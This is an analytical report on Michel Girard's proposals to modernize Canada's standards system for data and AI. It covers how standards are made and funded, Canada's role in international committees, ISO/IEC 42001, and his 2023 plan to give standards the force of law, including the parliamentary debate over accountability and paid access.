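# Michel Girard's proposals for modernizing Canada's standards system for the digital economy

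## How Canada makes standards, and Girard's place in the system

Michel Girard is a senior fellow at the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario, and a former vice president of the Standards Council of Canada (SCC), the federal Crown corporation that oversees the country's standards system. Since 2018 he has argued that Canada's system for making technical standards, which developed around wiring, boilers and elevators, must change to handle data, digital products and AI. He has argued this in a series of CIGI papers, a 2020 talk to public servants and 2024 testimony to Parliament. At first he called for Canadian capacity and a Canadian voice abroad. By 2023 he was proposing to give standards the force of law, and he then proposed advisory bodies and codes that would need no new legislation.

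Few people outside the standards system know how it works. Girard (2023) conceded in *Enhancing Compliance with Privacy Legislation through Standardization* that most decision makers give it little thought and that some people find the Canadian version opaque.

### What a standard is

A standard is a document in which the affected parties set out, by consensus, requirements or guidance for a product, service or system. For example, the Canadian Standards Association (CSA) publishes standards for circuit breakers, and a laboratory can test a sample against them. Standards also cover digital systems. CAN/CIOSC 101, a Canadian standard from 2019, covers the ethical design and use of automated decision systems, meaning software that makes decisions or helps people make them. Because there is no single object to test, an assessor has to look at how an organization builds and runs the system.

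Parliament or a provincial legislature passes statutes, and a cabinet, minister or agency makes regulations under powers that a statute grants. Both are binding. A standard comes from a committee that includes private companies, and a firm may ignore it until a contract or a law requires it. Regulators usually make a standard mandatory in their jurisdiction through incorporation by reference, which means naming it in a regulation, either in a fixed edition or "as amended from time to time". A model code, such as a building code, states goals and values and lists approved standards for meeting them. Its drafters expect governments to adopt it as law.

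### Who does what

Parliament created the SCC in 1970. The SCC accredits, or formally recognizes as competent, the standards development organizations (SDOs) that write standards, and it approves their documents as National Standards of Canada. It does not write standards itself. The federal government appoints up to ten of the 13 members of its governing council. The other three hold their seats through two advisory committees, one for the provinces and territories and one for the SDOs. As a result, the council in 2024–25 included the head of standards planning at UL Standards & Engagement, which the SCC accredits.

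The SCC began with four SDOs. CSA dates from 1919, Underwriters Laboratories of Canada (ULC) from the 1920s, the Canadian General Standards Board from 1934 and Quebec's Bureau de normalisation from 1961. In 2012 the SCC also started accrediting American organizations, because Canadian industry and regulators were already using their standards. There were 12 accredited SDOs in 2020, and the SCC's corporate plan for 2025–26, *A future-ready Canada through standardization*, puts the number at 16.

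Of these bodies, the Digital Governance Standards Institute (DGSI) matters most to Girard's argument. It specializes in digital technologies, a field in which Canada had no standards body of its own before 2018, and grew out of the CIO Strategy Council, now the Digital Governance Council. In May 2024 the SCC also accredited the standards arm of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a large American-based professional body whose standards work includes AI and child online safety, according to the SCC's 2024–25 annual report, *Growth and prosperity through standardization*.

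Checking that products and organizations meet the standards is called conformity assessment, and it covers testing, inspection, certification and audit. A manufacturer signs a contract with a certification body, which tests prototypes and production samples and lets compliant products carry its mark. Provincial inspectors visit shops and take unmarked products off the shelves, but regulators do not retest certified goods unless consumers report systematic defects. Auditors, rather than laboratories, assess compliance with standards for how an organization manages quality or risk. The SCC also accredits these assessors, and it had 635 accreditation customers in 2024–25.

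When regulators expect to cite a standard later, a few of them join the committee that drafts it and vote on the result. Their vote does not bind them, and after the standard is published, each decides whether to adopt it as written, adopt it with changes, or not adopt it.

Much of the work happens abroad, at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), where each member country has one vote. Their joint subcommittee, SC 42, handles AI. Canada forms its position on an international committee's drafts through a mirror committee, a national group of experts that follows the same work. Under its rules, the Standards Council of Canada (SCC, 2021) evaluates an application to form each mirror committee. According to the corporate plan, Canada has more than 2,800 members on over 400 international committees. At the end of 2024–25,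 Canadians held 244 leadership posts on these committees, 28 as chair and most of the others as convenors, who run working groups.

### From notice to National Standard

An SDO that wants to write a National Standard first files a notice in the SCC's Central Notification System. It has to show that no international standard already meets the need, that a new document would bring a net benefit and that at least one stakeholder group supports it. Interested parties then have 15 days to object, and can ask for a different SDO to do the work. If an international standard exists, an SDO can adopt it as a National Standard, generally without changing the text.

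The SDO next assembles a technical committee, usually of 16 to 32 volunteers, and appoints a secretary to handle procedure and paperwork. The SCC requires a balance among industry, regulators, academics or other technical experts, and consumer representatives. The DGSI runs its committees through online software and has let some of them grow past 100 members, but it must still include members from every category.

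Drafting often starts from a "seed document" that one of the participants brings. Girard notes that committee chairs and convenors write the drafts, which is why people compete for those positions. Once a first edition is out, whole industries may have retooled to meet it, so members are reluctant to reopen the text and latecomers struggle to get their ideas included. A firm that joins early may even have its own technology written into the requirements. Girard's case for a stronger Canadian presence abroad relies heavily on the importance of taking part early.

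When the committee has a draft, the SDO posts it for public comment. According to an SCC witness's testimony to Parliament, reproduced on openparliament.ca, the public has 60 or 90 days to comment, and the chair of the technical committee must examine every comment and ensure it gets a written reply.

The committee then votes on the document, which needs consensus to pass. Consensus means substantial agreement, which is much more than a simple majority but not necessarily unanimity. At least one member of each stakeholder group must also vote yes, so the consumer representatives can together block a document that everyone else on the committee wants. SDOs also set numerical thresholds. For example, ULC Standards' *Standards Development Process* includes a test of two-thirds of the votes cast.

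The SDO submits the approved text to the SCC, which checks whether the committee followed the rules and leaves technical decisions to the committee. The Canadian General Standards Board's *How standards are developed* describes the same process, with ratification as a separate step between the committee's ballot and publication. The SCC's rules also require SDOs to notify the public when work begins, when a draft is ready for review and when the standard is published, according to Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Notification of Standardization Activities*. This practice follows a World Trade Organization code, since a national standard can act as a trade barrier if foreign suppliers learn of it too late.

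After publication, the committee must reaffirm, revise or withdraw the standard at least every five years. A review does not always lead to a new edition, so some standards go a long time without one. On December 2, 2026, the Mental Health Commission of Canada announced a revision of the country's standard on psychological health in the workplace, thirteen years after the first edition (*National standard updated for a changing world of work*, 2026).

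Development time is central to the complaint that standards cannot keep up with software. Most SDOs used to need 18 to 36 months for a new standard. Girard writes that Canadian SDOs can now finish one within a year, and that those in the digital field can finish one in months and update it annually. His source for the claim about digital SDOs is the Digital Governance Council's own website, so it is better read as what the method allows than as a measured average. SDOs can also issue a technical specification after limited peer review when speed matters more than full consensus.

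### How far regulation already relies on standards

In 2020, federal, provincial and territorial regulations contained 6,073 references to standards and safety codes, 1,535 of them federal and 4,538 provincial or territorial. A code that several provinces cite can be counted several times. In an earlier count, the SCC found 1,377 references in 135 federal regulations, which 19 departments and agencies maintained.

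In 2018, about 38 percent of federal regulators' references to standards were to Canadian ones, 21 percent were to international ones, and most of the rest were to those of other countries or regions. The subjects Girard lists are overwhelmingly physical, such as pressure vessels, elevators, medical devices and organic food. Canadian regulators therefore have long experience of relying on outside standards, but little of it concerns data.

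Girard credits the system with low rates of accidents, injuries and deaths from defective products, and says many people believe similar results are possible for privacy. He gives no figures for the safety claim. The privacy claim is harder to assess, because the safety record depends on laboratories testing physical samples and inspectors removing goods from shops, and these methods are hard to apply to a company's handling of personal information.

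### Who pays

The SCC's funding comes from public money and fees. The table gives the main items from its annual report and its *Quarterly Financial Performance* (2026), which covers the first nine months of the following fiscal year.

| Millions of Canadian dollars | Year to March 31, 2025 | Nine months to December 31, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal appropriations | 25.6 | 19.8 |
| Accreditation fees | 11.4 | 10.0 |
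| Royalties from sales of standards | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Operating expenses | 35.7 | 29.5 |
| Surplus | 5.8 | 2.8 |

Parliament thus provided a little over 60 percent of the SCC's income in 2024–25. Only $11.5 million of the appropriation was base funding. Most of the rest was for specific programs, including $1.9 million for the federal AI strategy and $1.8 million for data governance and digital credentials. The surplus came largely from projects that ran late, and the SCC has already committed its accumulated reserves. According to its corporate plan, a decade of inflation has eroded the permanent funding. The 2024 federal budget added a one-time $7.2 million, with the last instalment in 2025–26, and the plan forecasts deficits after that. Girard's proposals would give the SCC more work and so would need a source of funding.

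Most SDOs get no regular government funding. They hold copyright in their standards and sell copies or subscriptions to users such as manufacturers and laboratories. CSA and Underwriters Laboratories also have testing and certification businesses, and can use part of the profit to write standards. Exceptions include the Canadian General Standards Board, which is part of a federal department, and Accessibility Standards Canada, which spends money voted by Parliament, as its *Quarterly Financial Report for the Quarter ended June 30, 2026* shows. Sponsors sometimes pay for a particular standard. The SCC has a federal program that contracts with SDOs for standards on climate-resilient infrastructure, and provincial safety officials have occasionally pooled funds for a standard they needed.

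Sales are under pressure because people who must obey a standard increasingly object to paying to read it. Some SDOs now offer free read-only access to standards that regulations cite, and the DGSI lets anyone download all of its documents, so it needs other sources of income. The Standards Council of Canada expects sales to level off or fall, and lists the demand for free access among the financial risks it is monitoring.

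The largest contribution, the salaries and travel that employers generally cover for volunteer committee members, may never appear in any of these accounts. A company can justify the cost if it hopes to be first to market with a product that meets the new standard. A consumer group can expect no such return, and a small firm may be unable to spare the person. A committee can therefore have a seat for every interest and still hear much more from some than from others.

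### Girard's career and affiliations

Girard has worked inside this system. He holds a doctorate in history from the University of Ottawa and spent 22 years as an executive in government and the non-profit sector. He was director of international affairs at the federal environment department and later ran CSA's Ottawa office. From 2009 to 2018 he worked at the SCC, where he became vice president for strategy. He managed the negotiation of the standards clauses in Canada's trade agreement with the European Union and in the Canadian Free Trade Agreement, which governs trade among the provinces. He also led the SCC project that monitors standards in Canadian regulations, which is the source of the reference counts he now cites.

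After leaving the SCC, Girard joined CIGI, which has received support from the federal and Ontario governments and from its founder, the technology entrepreneur Jim Balsillie. Girard also advises companies on using standards to reach foreign markets, and he contributes to the Digital Governance Council and to the standards work of the DGSI. His biography in the 2023 paper discloses his ties to these two bodies. The ties are relevant to assessing his proposals because both bodies would get more work if Canada wrote more digital standards and cited more of them in regulation. His account of procedure matches what the SCC and the SDOs publish, but his claims about how quickly and how well the newer digital bodies work have less independent support.

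## 2018 to 2020: building Canadian capacity and influence in digital standards

Girard's first CIGI papers dealt with Canada's lack of capacity to develop digital standards. In *Canada Needs Standards to Support Big Data Analytics*, Girard (2018) wrote that the country had "virtually no institutional capacity" to develop standards for information and communication technology. The CIO Strategy Council had started its standards work only earlier that year. He argued that Canadian technology firms had for decades adapted to rules that the technology giants set through US-led private consortia and open-source platforms, and that the same could happen with big data.

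Girard thought organizations tend not to share data when they don't know who will own it afterward or how others will store and dispose of it. Large platforms collect data from their own users and don't depend on others to share it, so they gain an advantage while Canadian firms wait. Standards could settle definitions, ownership, quality grades and privacy requirements. Girard proposed a standards collaborative, a forum that would draw up a roadmap of the standards Canada needed for big data analytics.

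In a 2020 talk to federal public servants, part of the Canada School of Public Service's *The New Economy Series*, Girard counted more than 200 bodies writing standards or specifications for the sector, only one of them based in Canada. Tens of thousands of Canadians took part in American standards bodies, by his account, but they had few places at home to agree on what Canada wanted.

### Data value chains

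In *Standards for the Digital Economy*, Girard (2019) explained the purpose of the new standards. He started from 2018 reports in which more than 80 industry and thought leaders, convened by the federal government, urged Canadian industries to digitize. He proposed "data value chains", in which the organizations along a supply chain share data, analyze it together and use the results. He wrote that the vast majority of data analytics in Canada then took place inside single organizations.

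His worked example is food. The agri-food report had complained that businesses kept data in different formats on different platforms, and that bottlenecks held up the transport of goods. Girard divided the solution into three stages:

- **Collection and grading.** Weather services, farm suppliers, farmers, shippers and processors gather data, much of it from sensors. Each describes how its equipment collected the data, grades the quality, records who owns it and sets a price.
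- **Access and sharing.** A new kind of organization connects the data to its users, either by pooling it or by leaving it in place and controlling who may consult it. This organization checks identities, cleans and aggregates data to meet privacy rules, and tracks use. It also chooses the application programming interface, the agreed method by which one program requests data from another. More than 450 competing platforms for connected devices were on the market in 2018, so this choice matters a great deal.
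- **Analytics.** AI firms, researchers and the supply chain's own members work on problems that the members consider urgent, such as a transport bottleneck, and then test and sell solutions.

Standards are needed wherever data is shared. If a grain elevator and a railway record moisture or arrival times differently, for example, an analyst must convert their records before combining them.

Girard presents this value chain as hypothetical and suggests pilot projects to test it. He gives no cost estimate and no case in which common standards led competitors to share data. A standard can remove doubts about format, quality or ownership, but a food processor that profits from knowing more than its suppliers still has a reason to withhold its data. His argument is therefore strongest where the parties already want to cooperate but technical or legal uncertainty stops them.

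### The collaborative and its roadmap

In May 2019, five months after Girard's first brief, the SCC launched the Canadian Data Governance Standardization Collaborative. The SCC presents it as a response to the federal Digital Charter, a set of ten principles for digital and data policy, so it is uncertain how far Girard's brief influenced the decision. Three of the collaborative's four working groups had the same names as the three stages in his 2019 brief. That brief appeared four months after the launch, and the borrowing could have gone in either direction.

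The collaborative's job was to coordinate the work of standards bodies, and it wrote no standards itself. Anil Arora, the chief statistician of Canada, led it with Philip Dawson, who was then at Element AI. According to the Standards Council of Canada's *SCC's Innovation Initiative* (2021), 51 percent of the members came from industry, 29 percent from government, 9 percent from civil interest groups, 7 percent from academia and 4 percent from standardization bodies. It eventually had more than 220 members.

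The members had hoped to finish by the end of 2020, but the Standards Council of Canada's *Canadian Data Governance Standardization Roadmap* came out in 2021, with 35 recommendations that the working groups had distilled from hundreds of issues. One of its case studies shows the problems caused by a missing standard more clearly than Girard's food example does. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, health regions had no standardized codes for protective equipment, so Canada could deliver equipment to them but could not specify exactly which type was needed.

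The roadmap also raised the concern that the number of digital standards already in development was adding to confusion. This complicates the 2018 diagnosis, because Canada could be short of standards writers while Canadian firms faced too many standards. In that case, a guide to existing standards may help more than a new standard.

The drafters wanted the recommendations implemented within five years, by 2026. It is unclear how many Canada has carried out. The SCC pursued related work on digital credentials, including plans for an accreditation program, and was still receiving federal money for data governance and credentials in 2024–25, but this funding cannot be matched to particular recommendations.

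### A task force for like-minded countries

While the collaborative worked on Canadian needs, *Data Standards Task Force for Digital Cooperation* (Girard, 2020) proposed a new international institution. Its starting point was a United Nations panel that had acknowledged in 2019 that the world lacked data standards but had not recommended a new body to write them. Girard partly blamed the rivalry between the United States and China for this.

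Girard instead proposed a Data Standards Task Force of countries with similar values, modelled on the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical protocols. It would write standards that let data systems work together, and others to govern matters such as privacy, ownership and the use of automated decisions. The aim was a "single data zone" in which trustworthy data could circulate freely among members. Girard wanted the task force to work much faster than traditional bodies and to revise some standards continuously. Canada could promote it through its trade agreements with North American, European or Pacific partners.

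The internet model suits the mandate's technical protocols better than its privacy rules. Engineers have a strong incentive to follow a common protocol because equipment that departs from it may fail to connect. Breaking a privacy rule has no such automatic consequence, and countries that call themselves like-minded can still disagree about what the rules should be. Girard also wanted regulators and civil society to take part, which would make the faster timetable harder to meet. His plan did not include a budget.

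### The argument for committee seats

In the Canada School of Public Service talk, Girard explained why Canada should send more people to existing committees. Standards "are not neutral", he said, because they reflect the views of those who invest time and expertise in writing them. He added that no one on a committee will speak for an absent country, and that a country has to take part from the start because later editions rarely overturn the first.

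China began seeking key positions on international standards committees in 2010, and by 2020 it managed 64 ISO technical committees. Several were in fields important to Canada, such as aluminum ores, pipelines and hydro turbines. Girard said that China was displacing Canadians as committee chairs, and he expected a forthcoming plan, China Standards 2035, to extend the effort to AI, big data and 5G.

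Another speaker at the same event gave figures that support his view of the stakes. The SCC approved 435 National Standards in 2019–20, and 65.3 percent of them were adoptions of international standards. Committees abroad had therefore already agreed on much of the text that became Canadian standards that year.

Girard's claim about first editions needs some qualification, since he also recalled that one standards body had issued 11 versions of its standard for garage door openers in five years. Frequent revision is compatible with his point if the basic design survives, but it lets latecomers win changes. The figure for China counts positions held, and Girard named no standard that a Chinese-run committee had turned against Canadian interests. ISO's voting and consensus rules also limit what a chair can do alone.

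### Do committee seats bring exports?

Girard also argued that Ottawa should use standards to help more firms reach distant markets. Canada had about 43,800 exporters of goods, and 69.1 percent of them sold to only one country, usually the United States. The 805 firms that traded with more than 20 countries were fewer than 2 percent of the total but earned 41.1 percent of export value. He reasoned that firms selling to many countries need standards because they meet many different regulations.

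Girard described the link between export value and the number of markets as a correlation, and his figures cannot establish causation. Large firms have the capital and staff both to sell in 20 countries and to send people to standards committees. His figures do not identify which of the 805 firms helped write standards. A company can also meet a foreign standard it did not help write.

The Standards Council of Canada (SCC) has somewhat more direct evidence from a program, begun in 2017, that helps innovative companies use the standards system. The SCC says 59 percent of the companies it worked with reported higher exports, jobs or revenue as a direct result. It helped one of them, CarbonCure, which injects recycled carbon dioxide into concrete, get its patented method added to the relevant standard. The benefit to CarbonCure is easy to see, but the 59 percent figure is weaker evidence because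 it combines three outcomes, relies on the companies' own reports and has no comparison group.

Estimates of how much standardization contributes to the whole economy vary widely. The SCC credits it with 17 percent of growth in gross domestic product (GDP) and 38 percent of growth in labour productivity. *Overcoming Canada’s Disorganized and Ineffective Approach to Cyber Security Standards* (Rudolph, Cram and colleagues, 2025) cites an SCC estimate of $5.86 billion for 2019. In *A fix for Canada’s growing red tape problem*, Senator Colin Deacon mentions international research that puts the contribution at "up to 28 per cent" of GDP growth.

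These percentages are shares of growth, so in a year when the economy grows by 2 percent, a 17 percent share is about a third of a percentage point. They also cover standardization in general, and none of them isolates digital standards or the gain Girard's argument depends on, which is the extra gain from writing a standard instead of adopting one.

### ISO/IEC 42001 as a test case

Canada has tried Girard's approach with ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, roles and controls an organization uses to manage AI. An auditor using the standard examines these but does not certify that a particular model is safe or accurate.

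Marta Janczarski, the SCC's AI specialist, told the Canada School of Public Service audience in 2020 that Canada's mirror committee for SC 42 had proposed the standard and that the international committee had backed it unanimously. A Canadian also led the working group responsible for it. The mirror committee was small, with just over 40 members by 2021, which suggests that a mid-sized country can put a major standard on the agenda without a delegation the size of China's.

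It is harder to establish how much Canada shaped the content. In the Investment Reports interview *Chantal Guay* (2026), the SCC's chief executive said that leading the work allowed Canadian concerns and values into the final text, and that Canada often bridges stricter European and more market-driven American approaches. She did not name any requirement that exists because of Canada. Janczarski described standards of this type as adaptations of ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, so part of the design was inherited. Comparing Canada's proposals with the successive drafts would show its influence better than the leadership posts do.

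Commercial use came later. Sartoretto (2025), in *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness*, reported in September 2025 that MHM Advisory had become the first certification body with SCC accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001. Canadian organizations can now seek certification from an accredited body in Canada, but their foreign competitors can certify to the same standard. Any advantage for Canada would have to come from knowing the requirements early or from a standard that suits Canadian practice, and there is not yet evidence of either.

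### Choosing committees and paying for them

Girard asked the public servants for strong delegations in Canadian, American and international standards bodies, and for the institutional capacity to give those delegations a common position. He wanted regulators to join committees, and departments to help innovative companies reach global markets through standards. He did not specify a sum, the number of delegates or a source of funds, and his 2019 brief on data value chains does not include a budget either.

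The Standards Council of Canada (SCC) took up similar aims in its first national strategy since the one for 2009–2012. *Development of a National Standards Strategy* (2022) lists digital technology and advanced manufacturing together as one of five priority sectors, with a commitment to build capacity and international influence. The SCC also promises to explore more sustainable financial models, but gives no figures, and notes that many experienced committee members are retiring.

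ISO and IEC have more than 25,000 standards and hundreds of committees, too many for any country to staff them all. Guay told Investment Reports in July 2026 that the SCC was conducting a major review to match Canada's participation to national priorities. Girard had made a similar point in 2020, when he said that Canada must decide where it can accept being a "standards taker" and where it has to be a setter. Guay listed AI, emerging technologies and critical minerals among the areas to keep, but did not name any that Canada would leave.

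More seats on international committees would also do little to resolve disagreements within Canada. Years before Girard's proposals, a parliamentary witness quoted on openparliament.ca warned that Canada could spend heavily on international work and make no progress nationally without better coordination among the provinces. The Standards Council of Canada conceded in its strategy that the country often struggles to adopt even standards it helped write and promoted internationally. This is a serious problem for Girard's program, because Canadian firms gain less from a standard that provinces apply differently or not at all.

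Coordination is also weak within the federal government, according to Rudolph and colleagues. The 2025 National Cyber Security Strategy names the SCC as policy lead for cyber security standards, but the SCC cannot tell departments which standards to use. The Treasury Board Secretariat has that power, while other agencies give technical advice and run the government's systems. The paper recommends a task force under the industry minister and a public list of the standards that federal bodies apply. Amazon Web Services, which supported the paper and employs one of its authors, sells cloud services to governments and would benefit from simpler, more uniform requirements, but the division of powers the paper describes is on the public record.

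In December 2025, Deacon proposed amending the Statutory Instruments Act and removing the accreditation business from the SCC. He sees a conflict of interest in an organization that both oversees the writing of standards and sells accreditation, and he says separating the two would match practice in Australia, Britain and the United States. The 42001 standard illustrates his concern, because the SCC promoted it internationally and now earns fees from bodies that certify to it.

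Deacon overstates the conflict when he says that the SCC sets the rules and then charges firms to check whether they follow them. The SCC neither writes standards nor certifies firms, so any bias would arise less directly, from its financial interest in standards that create demand for certification. A split would remove that interest but also the SCC's second-largest source of income. Deacon does not say how the remaining organization would pay for its work, including the international participation that Girard wants to expand.

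The SCC does not appear to have answered him publicly. In her interview seven months later, Guay did not discuss a split. She spoke of standards, conformity assessment and accreditation as parts of one system that Canada should treat as a whole.

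## 2023: giving standards the force of law

Even if a country influences a standard abroad, it may have no way to make firms at home follow it. To address this problem, Girard proposed in *Canada needs its "New Approach" to streamline digital rulemaking* (July 2023) that Parliament recognize mandatory standards as law alongside regulations. He defended the idea before the House of Commons committee on government operations in May 2024.

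### How a standard becomes binding today

Under present law, a standard is binding only when a regulation incorporates it by reference. The regulation need not reproduce the standard's text (Standards Council of Canada, 2017). Under the *Statutory Instruments Act* (Justice Canada, 1985), a regulation can cite either a fixed edition of the standard or the standard as it changes over time.

A regulation that cites a fixed edition of a standard becomes outdated when the standard changes. For example, a December 2025 notice in the Canada Gazette (2025) shows that Transport Canada had last amended its vehicle-theft rule in 2011, and that the standards cited in the rule had since changed. One was a United Nations text from February 2009, whose successor includes safety provisions for digital keys. With a changing reference, each new edition becomes binding without further action by the regulator.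 Girard recommended this kind of reference to public servants in a 2020 talk at the Canada School of Public Service.

A regulation that names a standard must go through the usual steps, whichever kind of reference it uses. The Clerk of the Privy Council, who heads the federal public service, examines the draft in consultation with the deputy minister of Justice. They check that the parent statute authorizes it, that it does not use the power in an unusual or unexpected way, that it does not trespass unduly on rights, and that the drafting is sound. The government then registers the regulation and publishes it in the Canada Gazette, but does not have to do either for the standard itself. A joint parliamentary committee can later propose a resolution to revoke the regulation, which passes by default after 15 sitting days unless a minister files a motion against it.

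### Girard's separate track

In his opening statement, reproduced on openparliament.ca, Girard called standards "merely a footnote" in the Act. He wants the Act to recognize them as statutory instruments, the legal category that includes regulations. His alternative has four steps:

1. Parliament passes a law that sets out what companies must do and the penalties if they don't.
2. A minister asks the SCC for a standard on how to comply.
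3. An accredited SDO writes the standard through its usual consensus process.
4. The finished standard has the force of law, and no regulation has to name it.

Girard would give technical specifications and conformity assessment programs the same status as standards. Technical specifications are a weak point in the plan, because SDOs can issue them without the full consensus that Girard relies on to justify making standards binding.

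Face recognition shows how the two routes differ. Suppose Parliament decided that stores using face recognition to spot known shoplifters must keep false matches low and delete everyone else's images. Under present law, a department would draft a regulation and look for a standard to cite. If there were none, it would have to write the testing method itself or wait for an SDO to take up the subject. Stores would have to comply once the regulation came into force. If the regulation cited the 2026 edition of a standard and the standards committee tightened the accuracy test in 2027, stores could keep using the old test until the department amended the regulation.

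Under Girard's proposal, the minister could send a request to the SCC while the bill was still before Parliament. The SCC would turn to an SDO, perhaps the DGSI, which he says already develops face recognition standards. A committee of retailers, software vendors, regulators, academics and consumer representatives would set the test method, the maximum error rate and the deletion period. Once both the standard and the law were in place, stores would have to follow the standard, including any later editions.

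Much of this flexibility is already available. A short regulation can cite a face recognition standard as amended from time to time, and stores would then have to meet each new edition. Girard praised Health Canada, which keeps a list on its website of standards that manufacturers can use to comply with the medical devices regulation. When a new hip replacement part comes to market, the department can add a standard to the list without changing the regulation. Girard's track would add a formal power to order the first edition, and would remove the need for a regulation to give the standard legal force. Parliament could create the power to order standards and still require a regulation to adopt them.

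Removing the regulation would also be difficult. Under the Act, a statutory instrument counts as a regulation if a law sets a penalty for breaching it, so a mandatory standard backed by penalties would count as one. It would need the same examination, registration and publication as any other regulation, in both official languages, unless Parliament exempted it. The new track would save little time without an exemption, but an exemption would remove those checks. Girard did not tell the committee whether he wanted one.

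He also gave two accounts of how long standards should replace regulations. In his opening statement, he presented them as a permanent alternative. Later he told Julie Vignola, a Bloc Québécois MP, that Parliament should first legislate in broad terms, let regulators set standards while a technology is changing quickly, and regulate once it matures. The second account is easier to defend because it makes standards provisional, so the government can assess them before making anything permanent. The department would still have to write a regulation eventually.

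### The European model

Girard took his title and the idea of ministerial requests from the European Union's New Approach, begun in 1985. A European law sets essential requirements, for example that a toy must not endanger the child using it. The European Commission then asks the European standards bodies to write standards that supply the technical detail. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's official journal, a product that meets it gains a "presumption of conformity". This means authorities must assume that the product satisfies the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they have evidence that it does not.

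According to the House of Commons of Canada transcript, Girard told the committee that industry "has to comply with" such a standard after publication, but this overstates its force. A European manufacturer can generally depart from the standard if it can prove another way that its product meets the essential requirements. Most companies follow the standard because doing so is cheaper and safer.

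Girard's proposal is therefore stricter than its model. If the standard itself is mandatory, a company with a better method of protecting face images might be unable to use it until the committee revises the standard. That would be an odd result for a reform meant to keep up with technology. Canada could avoid it by copying the presumption of conformity. Companies would then have to obey the statute, and following the standard would be one reliable way to do so.

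His other foreign examples do not involve mandatory standards either. He noted that the White House regularly asks the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for standards, including for AI, but NIST is not a regulator and cannot compel private companies to follow them. He also described a British list of recognized standards, published online, with which people "know they have to comply". British designated standards work much like European ones and are generally voluntary. The examples from all three jurisdictions support his point that governments can ask for standards early, but they do not show that standards should be legally binding on their own.

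### How quickly committees can write binding rules

Girard's main argument is that standards are faster than regulations. He told the committee that Canada would not have AI regulations before 2028, which he called "ridiculous", but that with mandatory requests AI standards could be in place within a year. He said the DGSI, to whose standards work he contributes, can write a standard in that time. Keith Jansa, who then ran the CIO Strategy Council, had gone further in 2020 and spoken of "months, not years".

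The council's early record is consistent with the slower of these estimates. It began its standards work in 2018 and had a standard for automated decision systems in 2019. But that standard was voluntary, so companies could ignore any clause they disliked. Companies have a reason to contest clauses that will bind them, and the committee has to deal with every comment. The council may therefore not be able to develop mandatory standards as quickly.

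Girard's favourite example of speed, the garage-door standard with 11 new versions in five years, is probably UL 325, an American safety standard. The Federal Register (2015) also reports 11 revisions, but over the roughly eight years after 2007, when the American government last updated its mandatory rule to match the standard. If these are the revisions Girard had in mind, they took about three years longer than he said, though the committee was still much faster than the regulator.

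Canada was slower to update its standard for the same product. CSA Group's *CSA C22.2 NO. 247:14 (R2019)* (2014), which covers operators for doors and gates, replaced a first edition from 1992, so Canada went 22 years between editions while the American committee revised its text repeatedly. The two countries' requirements matched only after a joint standard came out in May 2017, according to UL's *New US & Canada Binational Standard Published for Door and Gate Operators* (2018). A standards body can move quickly when its members see a need, but the method doesn't guarantee that it will. Revising a familiar document is also easier than writing the first standard for a new technology.

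Europe's AI Act, which Girard held up to the committee as a model, is a closer test of his proposal. The European Commission formally requested standards for the law in May 2023, although Girard said it had requested ten standards that December, three months before the law passed. The request covered ten subjects, including risk management, data quality and human oversight, and gave the standards bodies until April 2025, a deadline they missed. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the law's requirements for high-risk AI, until as late as December 2027 for many systems, largely because the standards were not ready.

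The Commission had asked for standards early, as Girard recommends, but two years were not enough. The proposed date of December 2027 is barely earlier than 2028, the date he thought ridiculous for Canada. European committees had to reconcile the views of many countries on a broad law, so a Canadian committee with a narrower task might well do better. But the case also shows a risk in his plan, which is that a slow committee delays the law too if companies can comply only through a standard.

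### Who would answer for the rules

Taylor Bachrach, a New Democrat MP, pressed Girard hardest at the hearing. Citing the online harms bill then before Parliament, he asked whether an arm's-length standards body should settle disputed questions about online safety. He said these questions involve subjective judgments, which Parliament would be giving to "an unaccountable body". Face recognition raises the same difficulty, because a laboratory can measure how often a system misidentifies shoppers but cannot determine how many a store should be allowed to wrongly suspect.

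Girard answered that regulators vote on the committee that develops a standard, and that a standard they oppose together will not advance. He added that Canada can change an international standard it finds too weak. Regulators, he said, "have the last word" on the document they adopt. That is true today, because each regulator decides after publication whether to cite the standard. But he had told the committee questioning him that standards on the new track would have the force of law "once they were developed". Unless the amended Act still let regulators decide separately whether to adopt a standard, they would have only their votes on the committee developing it.

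Bachrach said the process sounded "an awful lot like the process for creating regulations" (openparliament.ca). Girard replied that the standards system has the right checks and balances and works faster. However, each check Parliament adds to satisfy Bachrach would reduce that speed advantage.

The American garage-door rule offers a compromise. Under the law that made UL 325's protections against entrapment mandatory, the standards body notifies the Consumer Product Safety Commission when it revises them. The commission can then block a revision by determining within 30 days that it does not serve the law's purposes. A Canadian minister could have a similar veto, which would make an elected person responsible for the decision without requiring a new regulation for every revision.

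Recognition as a statutory instrument would bring some parliamentary oversight, since the Act refers every such instrument to a scrutiny committee. The power to propose revocation covers only regulations, so Parliament would need to extend that power if it exempted standards from being classed as regulations. Whatever the standards process, incorporation by reference must stay within the authority that the parent statute grants, as a witness told an earlier parliamentary committee in evidence on openparliament.ca. A vague statute would leave a great deal of policy to a standards committee.

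Bachrach also asked about industry capture, in which regulated companies come to control the rules. Labour representatives had complained that government drafts regulations with industry and consults unions only afterward. Girard pointed to balanced committees, a duty to deal with every comment, and open membership at the Digital Governance Standards Institute, which describes its technical committees as open to anyone with an interest in the subject. He told another MP that there is "no regulatory capture or industry capture".

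He offered no evidence for such a broad claim. Open membership and the consumer representatives' power to block a standard help little if consumer groups cannot afford to take part. Public funding for consumer seats would address the objection better than another assurance about openness, and it would matter more once the standards were mandatory.

### Paying to read the law

A mandatory standard raises a further problem if people must buy it. The *Statutory Instruments Act* requires the regulator to ensure that an incorporated document is accessible. No one can be convicted or given an administrative penalty for failing to comply with a document that was not accessible at the time. The Act does not require free access, so a regulator may be able to meet its duty with a document that is on sale.

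Canadian courts have protected the SDOs' business model. In 2018 the Federal Court of Appeal ruled for CSA against P.S. Knight, a company that produced a competing version of the Canadian Electrical Code. The majority held that CSA kept its copyright even though governments had incorporated the code into law. In March 2024 the European Court of Justice put more weight on access, in a case that two non-profit groups had brought about toy safety standards. It held that the public interest required the European Commission to disclose the standards the groups had requested, because such standards form part of EU law. The court did not abolish copyright in standards, but its reasoning makes it harder to defend charging people to read them.

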